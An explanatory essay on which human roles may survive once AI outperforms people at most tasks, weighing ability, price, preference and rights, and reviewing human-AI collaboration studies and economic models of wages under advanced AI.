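# Human roles when AI is better at most tasks: which ones last, and how a society can choose them

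## The question, and four reasons a role might stay human

The question of human roles under advanced AI is which jobs and offices people should continue to hold once AI systems do most tasks better than people can. For most of the history of automation, workers moved towards the tasks machines could not yet do, and schools trained children for them. That method stops working when machines can do nearly everything. Legislatures, professions, employers or customers then have to decide which positions people keep, and they may decide for quite different reasons. Economics is relevant because it can help predict what anyone would still pay a person to do. Moral philosophy is also relevant, because some people hold that a human ought to do certain things whatever the price.

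### Tasks, jobs and roles

A task is one piece of work, a job is a paid bundle of tasks, and a role is a recognised position with duties and standing, paid or not. A hospital doctor's tasks include reading scans, taking a patient's history, adjusting a drug dose, writing up notes and telling a family that the treatment has failed. An AI system may be far better than she is at one of these and useless at the next. Together they make up her job, for which the hospital pays her a single salary. Her role allows her to prescribe by law, patients tell her things they tell nobody else, and a regulator can strike her off. If software takes over the scans and the notes, her job changes, and the hospital may employ fewer doctors, but the role continues. A job can also continue after the role is lost, as when a hospital keeps a full staff of doctors who only countersign the software's decisions. Jurors,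 parents and volunteer football coaches have roles without having jobs, so many roles could remain even if few jobs did.

Economists distinguish between absolute and comparative advantage. Whoever is more productive at a task has an absolute advantage in it. Whoever gives up less other work to do the task has a comparative advantage in it, even if they are worse at it. Suppose that in an hour, on a fixed amount of compute (the computing capacity that AI runs on), an AI system can read 300 scans or hold 6 consultations, while a doctor can read 10 scans or hold 2 consultations. The AI has the absolute advantage in both, but it gives up 50 scans for each consultation and the doctor gives up only 5, so she has the comparative advantage in consultations. If she takes over two consultations from the AI, she reads 10 fewer scans and the AI reads 100 more, so the hospital gains 90 scans. This gain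 depends on compute being scarce. If the hospital had idle machines, the AI could hold the consultations without reading fewer scans. The example also doesn't determine what the doctor would earn for her hour.

The labour share also matters. This is the part of national income that people receive as wages rather than from owning things such as land, companies or computers. It can fall a long way while plenty of people still have work.

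Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all economically useful work. Much of the framework below comes from the economist Daniel Susskind's account of the limits to automation. He defines AGI more strictly, as machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people do. Under his definition, machines have an absolute advantage in every task, so any role that stays human must do so for some reason other than people being better at it.

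### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has not reached that point, though it has moved towards it quickly. One of the more direct measures is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and audio. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched, which Clark (2026) dates to October 2025 in *Import AI 464*. By the following summer the best score was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, achieved that score. Anthropic launched a later version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November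 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in testing before its release, among other results, the newer model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal proof in 30 hours.

At a score of 15.8%, the professional still did better on about five projects in six. In the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken a human longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Knowing how long or how hard work is for people is therefore little help in predicting which roles will go first.

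Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and pointed out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real job includes working out what the task is, so a high score would not show that AI can do a digital profession from end to end. A test on less tidy tasks supports their point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Epoch AI is one small employer with one kind of work, but that work is research and analysis on a computer, where one would expect current models to do well.

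How much businesses use AI is a separate question from what AI can do. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Between December 2025 and May 2026, about 17% to 20% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of December 2026 the figure was 25.0%, and above 60% for computing and publishing firms, according to Goldman Sachs's tracker of the same survey, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one, because large firms adopt sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use around the turn of the year at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by employment. It also shows that use was often shallow, with 57% of adopting firms using AI in three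 business functions or fewer.

The effect on employment is smaller still. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and by that October the monthly number had dropped to about 1,200. As Lichtenberg notes in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026), the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it is better read as a minimum. Goldman thinks the wave of layoffs is late but still coming. The sceptics in Lichtenberg's piece argue instead that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

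Both explanations could be partly right, but the difference matters for policy. A role that survives only because an employer has not yet replaced the person in it has no lasting protection. Delay gives a society time to choose, but several years of little change would not show that these roles are safe.

### Susskind's three limits to automation

Economists used to look for a fixed boundary between the tasks machines could take over and those they couldn't. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that machines could take over "routine" tasks, which people can spell out as explicit rules, but not tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Medical diagnosis seemed safe from automation, since no doctor can fully write down how she exercises judgement. Machines learned to diagnose anyway, by comparing each new case with patterns in many thousands of old ones rather than copying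 the doctor's judgement. Susskind concludes that a task that is hard for a machine imitating a human by following rules may not be hard for a machine that works differently. He proposes that we instead assume "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and unpredictably take on more of what people do, with no fixed limit.

Even then, Susskind finds three limits that could leave some tasks for people, and none of them depends on a machine being unable to do the task.

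His general equilibrium limit applies the hospital arithmetic to a whole economy. In recent economic models, tasks lie along a spectrum, with a cut-off between those that machines do and those that people do. Prices and productivity both help set the cut-off. Some robots fold laundry more productively than a human cleaner, but hardly anyone buys one because the cleaner is cheaper. Even if machines were better at everything, leaving people idle would waste their labor, so people can still have some tasks in these models. The models differ on how many tasks people keep and at what wage, and in some the wage falls to zero.

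The other two limits depend on the difference between a task's outcome and the process of carrying it out. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still watch humans play, so they evidently aren't watching for the best available moves. Susskind calls this a preference limit and gives several reasons for it. People may find beauty in something because a human made it, or admire achievement measured against human powers. They may also want someone to feel their distress as well as recognise it, and he thinks no present machine can feel it.

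He sees limits to this argument. Professionals often say that the personal touch is essential to their work when it was only the customary way of getting a result. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts and taxpayers accepted software because they only wanted to pay for their groceries and file their returns. Even among people who do prefer a human, few would still choose a human diagnosis if the machine's became far better, and tastes may in time shift towards machine-made things.

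A moral limit applies where people think a human *ought* to perform the task, as many do about passing a prison sentence or deciding to fire a weapon. Some follow Kant in holding that only a rational being can exercise moral judgement and that a machine can at most copy it. Others say that only a human can answer for the decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas adds that a human judge has a solidarity with the person in the dock that no machine could share. Susskind argues that whether such a limit holds against better machines depends on whether the reasons for it involve results. If people want human judges because they explain their decisions better, an AI that gives even better explanations would defeat that argument. No technical progress can refute someone who wants human judges regardless of results, though that position will get harder to hold as the gap between human and AI results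 grows. That seems right, and it means that the most durable arguments for a human role also require people to accept the worst outcomes for its sake.

### Four grounds for a human role

For practical purposes, these limits need one addition and one change. The addition is ability, meaning that people still do the work better than AI. Susskind's definition of AGI rules this out from the start, but in December 2026 many roles still depend on it, including grading the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI grader on the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the grader passed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. The AI grader missed faults because it struggled with the same professional software as the AI workers. A better grader could end the human role next year, and nobody would have much reason to object.

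The change narrows the moral limit to rights. Saying that a human ought to do a task doesn't identify whom a government would wrong by letting a machine do it. A right identifies a person, such as a defendant, patient or citizen, with a claim that somebody else has a duty to meet even when doing so is inconvenient. Some moral convictions will not qualify as rights, and excluding them is one reason for the change.

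That leaves four possible reasons to keep a role human. People may do the work better (ability), or do it worse but cost less once we count what the machine could be doing instead (price). The buyer may want a person (preference), or someone may have a claim to one (right). All four could apply in the doctor's day. She may still take a better history from a confused patient, and she may cost less for a routine follow-up. The family may want to hear bad news from her in particular. A patient whom the hospital means to detain against his will may have a right to have a person decide.

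It helps to keep the four reasons separate because they fail in different ways. A new model can remove a human advantage in ability within months. Cheaper compute undermines an advantage in price, and a generation that grew up with AI doctors might not share its parents' preferences. Rights do not lapse in these ways, but a court or ministry can weaken one without changing its wording. Defenders of a profession also tend to switch between reasons, arguing that they are safer than the machine and then, when the trials go against them, that patients like them better. The second argument may be good, but it needs its own evidence.

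The differences also suggest an order for the decisions. A government, profession or citizens' body can first ask whether people are better at the work, then whether wages would keep them in it, then whether buyers would keep paying extra for a human. Where the answer is yes and likely to stay yes, a rule reserving the work for people adds little. Rights have to be considered separately, because a person can have a right to a human even when no market would supply one. Competition complicates these decisions, because it may lead firms and countries to drop human roles that most of their members would rather keep.

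The next, larger decision is how much authority over a society's direction, if any, to give AI. Requiring judges to be human achieves less if AI writes the laws they apply. It makes sense to settle that larger decision before drafting a rule that reserves a particular role, working out what the rule costs and who will fill the posts, finding the money, and setting a date to review it.

### What it means for a role to be stable

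Forecasts that "there will always be human doctors" are hard to assess because many different futures would make them true. A country might keep a few hundred doctors as a luxury for the rich. Professional chess survived the computer in roughly this way, and it supports few players. The country might instead keep as many doctors as before at wages that barely cover their rent, which comparative advantage does not rule out. Or it might keep just as many on good salaries but have them approve whatever the software recommends, in which case the role would survive in name only.

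Anyone who claims that a role is stable therefore has to say how many people hold it, what they earn and what they decide. Which of these matters most depends on the role's purpose. A role meant to give people a living has failed if only a handful of celebrated practitioners remain. When the purpose is to protect patients from an unaccountable decision, a few hundred doctors with real authority may do more good than fifty thousand without it. Low pay is mainly a problem when the people in a role have no other income. The role of juror has lasted for centuries, though jurors earn next to nothing for their service.

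## Testing whether a role can rest on human ability

A test of whether a role can rest on human ability has to compare three results on the same cases: AI alone, a person alone, and a person with AI. The answer depends on whether the person with AI does better than AI alone. A hospital that could run the AI without a doctor gains from having one only if the doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone by enough to justify the cost of the doctor's time.

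### The test with numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital reads X-rays for fractures. Doctors working alone misread 6% of them. Each error costs an average of $4,000 in delayed treatment and compensation, and a doctor's time costs $15 per X-ray. Over several years the hospital buys three models, each better than the last.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
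| Errors, AI alone | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors, doctor with AI | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Value of the doctor's review, per X-ray | $20 | $8 | −$6 |
| Cost of the doctor's review, per X-ray | $15 | $15 | $15 |

The review is worth the fall in the error rate multiplied by $4,000. With the first model, the doctor is worth her cost. With the second, she still makes the readings more accurate, but her time costs more than the errors she prevents unless each error costs over $7,500. Human review therefore remains worthwhile for longer in work where mistakes are expensive. With the third model, she introduces more errors than she corrects, so the hospital would be paying for less accurate readings.

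A trial that only compared doctors using AI with unaided doctors would show a large improvement in all three cases. That would be a good reason for doctors to use AI, but it would not show whether doctors using AI do better than AI alone.

### Two boundaries that failed

The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks failed to predict which work would stay human, because machines came to do non-routine tasks by other methods. The next argument was that although a machine might beat a person, a person working with a machine would still beat either one alone.

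After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human plays with a program's help, and argued that the same partnership would work in the wider labour market. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained against itself for a day, then played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one. It is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything to an engine like AlphaZero.

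The centaur argument was reasonable when it was made, because a weaker player can help a stronger one by catching its mistakes. But there was no guarantee that the stronger player would always make enough mistakes for this to help, or that a human would be the one to catch them.

### Studies of people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern outside chess. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people alone had done better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but where the AI had done better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54.

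One of those experiments gave people an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI when classifying pictures of birds. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, which is below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Average scores cannot establish this kind of explanation, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out. If it is right, people stop improving on the AI's results at about the time the AI becomes better than they are at the task.

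Most of the systems in those experiments predate generative AI. The same team has since built an automated review, in which AI agents find and read newer studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports similar results from the review's October run. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects collected included a measurement of AI alone, so fewer than one in ten can help to decide whether the person was needed. Pairs did better when people and AI took different parts of the work. The team treats this as a lead for further experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

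Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians worked through written cases of the kind they would normally send to a specialist. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than leading models did alone. The chat records help explain why they fell short of the models. Physicians who used the AI averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and left many of its sound recommendations out of their plans.

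The same study has the best evidence in favour of the doctors. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' own plans and the AI as they had used it. So the doctors' plans contained useful things that the AI had missed. But Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's work, and found that a team of models from different companies could beat the best single model, provided a strong model did the final review. A doctor therefore has to improve on the best arrangement without a doctor, which may involve several AI systems. The cases were written outpatient consultations, so the result provides little evidence about examining a patient or running a ward.

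Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials of physicians from 2024 to 2026, and doctors with AI did not reliably beat AI alone in any of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. One reason may be that doctors are slow to give up a first impression. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, and occasionally replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

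Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human about 60%. No combination of humans and AI beat the best model. A retail experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) found that automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, even though one might expect human intuition to matter most under high uncertainty.

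Professional forecasters are harder to beat than managers. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human figures come from July 2024 and from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. That objection is fair to the ForecastBench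 result but weaker against Wilson's, which used a team of professionals from the same season as the bots.

Neither contest measured forecasters working with AI, so the two together might still beat AI alone. They would have to beat it by a wide margin to pass the test, because hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The same paper lists kinds of questions on which AI forecasters are still largely untested, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

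### The abilities still proposed

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) divided American occupations into about 99,000 pieces of work and had AI models rate each one. One question was whether a person keeps the advantage because the work needs physical presence, interpersonal trust, legal or institutional authority, or tacit expert judgement. The list is a fair summary of the reasons people give when they defend a human role. But legal authority is not an ability, because even a skilled person must be given it. The list also omits taste, though an experiment with a market for computer games found no human advantage in taste.

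**Physical skill** is an area where machines currently lag behind people. The Remote Labor Index and the studies above barely measure it, because they test work that people can do on a computer or on paper. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar argue that nothing in the theory of computation stops a robot from constructing a building, and they point to factories that already run without people. Their argument rules out a permanent barrier but doesn't show when robots will catch up. A plumber in an old house faces far more variety than a robot on a production line, and building an affordable machine that can handle that variety may take a long time.

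**Judgement in real work** is another area where people lead AI, at present by a wide margin, as Epoch AI's test on its own research tasks showed. A person who decides which findings matter probably still adds a good deal to such work. But forecasting also takes judgement, and professional forecasters' lead over AI fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year.

**Checking AI's output** has a more detailed argument behind it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling with the price of compute, while the cost of checking it depends on human time, whose supply can't be expanded. They say AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds. On longer and riskier tasks, AI agents can do more than people have time to check. Human checking then becomes the scarce input,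 and people who do it well become valuable.

Checking could be scarce, though, even if people are no better at it than AI. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checking AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. This is a serious worry, and a human checker can help even when she is less accurate than the AI, because she makes different mistakes. But Wu and colleagues' results with mixed teams of models suggest that AI systems share only some of their blind spots, and developers have good reason to build checkers that share fewer. For now, human checkers can be clearly better than AI, as they were at grading the Remote Labor Index.

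Catalini and colleagues themselves call the human checker's position unstable. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would later become expert checkers, and today's experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Separately, overseers may lose skill through disuse. There is weak evidence that the supply of future experts is shrinking. Dominski and colleagues found that, over the three years to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in its exposure to AI. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that fewer were entering. But most of the fall was in office and customer service work, among people without degrees, and Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

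**Coordination** is the least familiar of these abilities, and ordinary tests miss it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing and would come last in a test of individuals. But adding them raises the best size for a firm from six people to seven and total output from about 165 units to 182, because they help everyone else work together better. The three-way test should therefore cover whole teams as well as individuals.

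Imas and colleagues describe current AI as "still fairly poor at coordinating". They cite research in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, as agents lost context in handovers or worked at cross purposes. But Imas and colleagues also see why AI might eventually coordinate better than people. Copies of one AI model can pass their entire working state to each other, while a person can only pass on a summary, and the copies have no careers of their own to protect. In the paper's economic model, once AI coordinates so well that bigger firms always produce more per worker, some of the human coordinators lose their work while the coders and writers keep theirs. The economic model is not a forecast, but it suggests that managers who are hard to replace today may not remain so.

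### Why ability cannot support a permanent reservation

If all these gaps close, AI will have reached AGI in Susskind's strict sense, and human ability will no longer protect any role. This is true even though a weaker partner can sometimes help a stronger one (the centaur argument), because giving a useful second opinion is also a task, and by assumption some AI system does it better.

This argument is true by definition, so it gives no evidence about whether or when AI will reach that point. It does limit the reasons a legislature can give. Suppose a law reserves bridge inspection for people because they find more cracks. Any new AI model might find more than they do, and the law's supporters would then need a different reason or should stop supporting it. Such a law can still be worth passing, because drivers cannot tell a good inspection from a bad one, and a contractor might switch to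 cheap AI several years before it is good enough. But the law makes sense only as a temporary measure, with someone responsible for retesting whether people still find more cracks.

### Saying what one wants, consenting and bearing witness

A few human activities seem to escape this argument, including saying what we want. Tuncdogan and Acar think that the last human job will be "human feedback provider", someone who tells AI what people want and takes part in its experiments. They add that even this job will end once a computer understands people completely. That seems right if the job is to supply information. People are often wrong about what they will enjoy, and a system with years of records might predict a diner's favourite dish better than the diner can.

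But when people say what they want, they are making a decision as well as giving information. A patient who chooses fewer side effects over a few more months of life is deciding what her doctors will do. An AI that correctly predicted her choice would not have made it for her, just as a perfect forecast of someone's vote would not count as their vote.

Consent shows the difference more clearly. A surgeon who could have asked a patient, but operated because a model gave a 99% chance that the patient would agree, has operated without consent. A parent can consent for a small child without knowing more medicine than the surgeon, because the parent has a recognised position, or standing. Some ability is necessary, since a patient has to understand roughly what the operation involves, but a patient who meets that threshold keeps the decision even if somebody else understands the operation better.

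Bearing witness depends partly on ability and partly on who the witness is. A camera usually records events better than memory does, and an AI that had studied all the footage of a massacre could give a court a fuller account than any survivor. But a better account from someone else would not be the survivor's testimony. She can say that it happened to her, and she can be questioned about it and punished if she lies.

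In each case, an AI could do better at the part that requires ability, but the human would still have a form of standing. Progress in AI does not directly threaten that standing, but lawmakers could weaken it, for instance by letting an AI system consent on behalf of unconscious patients or by accepting predicted preferences in place of stated ones. These forms of standing would also support very few jobs. For example, nobody pays patients to consent to their own treatment. A country could fully protect patients' consent, citizens' votes and survivors' testimony and still have no human doctors, officials or lawyers.

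## Testing whether wages would keep people in a role

Comparative advantage can leave people with work even when AI is better at every task. But it can keep them in a role only if an employer is willing to hire them at a wage they can live on. Even pessimists accept that people may find some work under AGI, and most of the disagreement is about what that work would pay.

### What the doctor could earn

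In the earlier hospital example, the doctor had a comparative advantage in consultations. In an hour she could hold 2 consultations or read 10 scans, while an hour of compute was enough for 6 consultations or 300 scans. To see what she might earn, suppose, again with invented figures, that each scan is worth $2 and that compute rents for $600 an hour, the value of the 300 scans it can read.

Two consultations would take the AI 20 minutes, or $200 of compute. The doctor holds two in an hour, so the hospital gains from hiring her at any wage below $200 an hour. She could make $20 an hour reading scans, so she gains from any wage above that. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage between the two suits them both, but it doesn't determine which. If many doctors compete for a few consultations, they may bid the wage down towards $20. If patients need more consultations than the doctors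 can hold, the AI holds the rest at $100 each, so the doctors can charge up to $100 too, or $200 an hour.

### Smith's case for plentiful jobs

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), uses this reasoning to make an optimistic argument. Smith assumes AI becomes better than people at everything. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value and an hour with a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human sees the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value. The argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks compute is such a limit, because people can work without it.

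Compute is limited for now. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, while the world has more than three billion workers. But agents can work around the clock, and the same chips could run billions of them on efficient open models. The shortage therefore mainly protects people whose work needs the strongest models.

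Smith also suggests that pay could rise, because people in a society made very rich by AI would happily spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. That conclusion doesn't follow from comparative advantage. Rich patients would pay a human doctor $2,000 only if an AI doctor cost at least as much or if they preferred a human, and that preference would be a separate reason for the role to survive.

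The hospital example also assumes that the doctor's consultations are as good as the AI's. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that a worse worker can waste valuable inputs, and that explaining a job to a person may take longer than AI would need to finish it. Suppose that in one consultation in a hundred, the doctor makes a $15,000 mistake that the AI would have avoided. At two consultations an hour, her mistakes cost an average of $300 an hour, which is more than the $200 of compute she saves. The hospital would lose money even if she worked for nothing. Comparative advantage is therefore more likely to keep people in work where mistakes cost little to fix.

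### The comparison with horses

People who doubt Smith's argument often point to horses. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something. But a horse needs food, a stable and someone to look after it, and once its work was worth less than these cost, owners had little reason to breed another. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* draws the general lesson that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to get the most output, but not what anyone earns.

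Albrecht (2026), whose *You are not a horse* gives the American figures, replies that demand for human labour would disappear only if nothing anyone bought had involved a person at any point in its supply chain. When AI makes some things cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and in the past much of that money went to services that employ a lot of people. Albrecht calculates that if AI took over 85% of the economy, and human labour made up at least 30% of the value of the rest, the labour share of the whole economy would still be at least 4.5%.

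That would be a far larger fall than the American labour share's drop from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, reported in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). If the share fell from 58.4% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow 13-fold to keep total wages the same, which would take about 130 years at 2% annual growth or 27 years at 10%. Albrecht is right that wages can rise while the labour share falls, and *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would currently raise average wages. Whether they keep rising depends on how quickly the economy grows as the share shrinks.

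Unlike horses, people also own the AI systems and can spend the gains on things other people produce, as *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out. They can also vote to tax the owners. Income from ownership or taxes could keep people fed without giving them jobs, so the fate of horses is a better guide to what could happen to wages than to whether people would survive.

### Restrepo's model

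A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo shows what would limit a person's wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts with one equation for each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour used, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's labour. For the doctor's consultations, α is a third of an hour of compute. If computers cannot do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo's model economy reaches AGI once α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work and therapy. He assumes that α then settles at some value above zero, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

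Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Possible examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples. The distinction is only about growth, so courts could be supplementary and still matter more to people than most of what is growing.

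In the model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food and computers did everything else. As compute expanded, the supply of everything else would grow but the supply of food would not. Food would become so valuable that someone would gain by moving compute into farming, even if α for farm work was very high. Farmers might keep working alongside the machines, but they would no longer be the only source of food.

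This is consistent with comparative advantage, which the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo explained using trade between two countries. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's example, with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is much larger, it cannot buy enough of either good from its small partner, so it makes both, and its own costs set their relative price. Under AGI, AI is in the position of the large country, so it need not specialise in some work and leave the rest to people. If the hospital's patients need 100 consultations an hour and its five doctors can hold ten, the AI has to hold the other 90, and nobody will pay a doctor more than the $100 that the AI costs.

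The most that a person can earn per hour is therefore:

highest wage = price of compute × α

For someone who can do several kinds of work, the relevant α is the largest one, from the work in which they save the most compute. The doctor saves 20 minutes of compute per hour in consultations and 2 minutes reading scans, so her wage can be at most a third of $600, or $200. People earn exactly this maximum if AI also does their best-paid work. Others do supplementary work that AI has left to them, and they earn less than the maximum, since AI would otherwise replace them. Restrepo explains that so many people are available for this work that wages are too low to justify using compute on it. They may have steady jobs, but their pay cannot keep up with economic growth.

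The labour share then tends to zero, because wages stop growing while the income from compute doesn't. For scale, Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, all human brains together still have at least several thousand times the computing power of all computers. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, computers would catch up in roughly ten to seventeen years. The comparison is crude, since AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work, but it suggests that the labour share could fall a long way within one person's career.

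### What happens when α falls

The table shows what happens to the doctor's highest wage if a new AI model needs only a tenth of the compute.

| Change | Compute that replaces an hour of her work | Price of an hour of compute | Her highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | $600 | $200 |
| AI ten times faster at consultations only | 2 minutes | $600 | $20 |
| AI ten times faster at both tasks, scans still worth $2 | 2 minutes | $6,000 | $200 |
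| AI ten times faster at both tasks, scans now worth $0.20 | 2 minutes | $600 | $20 |

When AI improves only at consultations, the doctor's highest wage falls by nine tenths, even though she is as good a doctor as before. When it improves at both tasks and scans keep their value, her highest wage doesn't change, because each hour of compute is now worth ten times as much. Smith makes a similar argument to people who say AI will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He says more productive AI makes society richer, which raises the value of AI's best uses, so more is lost by diverting it to anything else. This is a good answer if AI improves at everything equally. Restrepo's equations imply that if α fell by the same proportion for all work, wages would still buy as much output as before.

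The last row is more realistic, because scans would probably lose value once there were ten times as many. The doctor's $20 would then buy as many scans as $200 used to, but only a tenth as much housing unless rents fell too.

A worker fares worse if her work becomes easy for AI faster than other work does. If α kept falling towards zero for everything she could do, and the price of compute didn't rise to match, her highest wage would also fall towards zero. Restrepo's conclusion that every skill keeps a positive wage therefore depends on his assumption that α settles above zero. That assumption is reasonable, since any computation uses some resources, but a positive wage can still be tiny. After another tenfold fall, from $20 to $2 an hour, the doctor would earn about $4,000 a year working full-time.

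Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from the same research. Scoring 75% on a test of advanced science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises only 49% a year, so most of the fall probably comes from models that need less compute, which means a lower α.

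But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that what buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models generate so much more text for each task. Both findings can be true, because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, and buyers often choose a better model. The price of reaching a fixed score is probably the better guide to wages, because an employer who wants to replace someone only needs a model good enough for the job.

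### Whether workers would gain overall

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot lower the average wage below what people would earn without it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. But in a competitive economy that already uses its workers as productively as possible, moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone.

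The argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, its members have to outbid the owners of AI for it. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A rise in that total would not help a tenant who owns no land.

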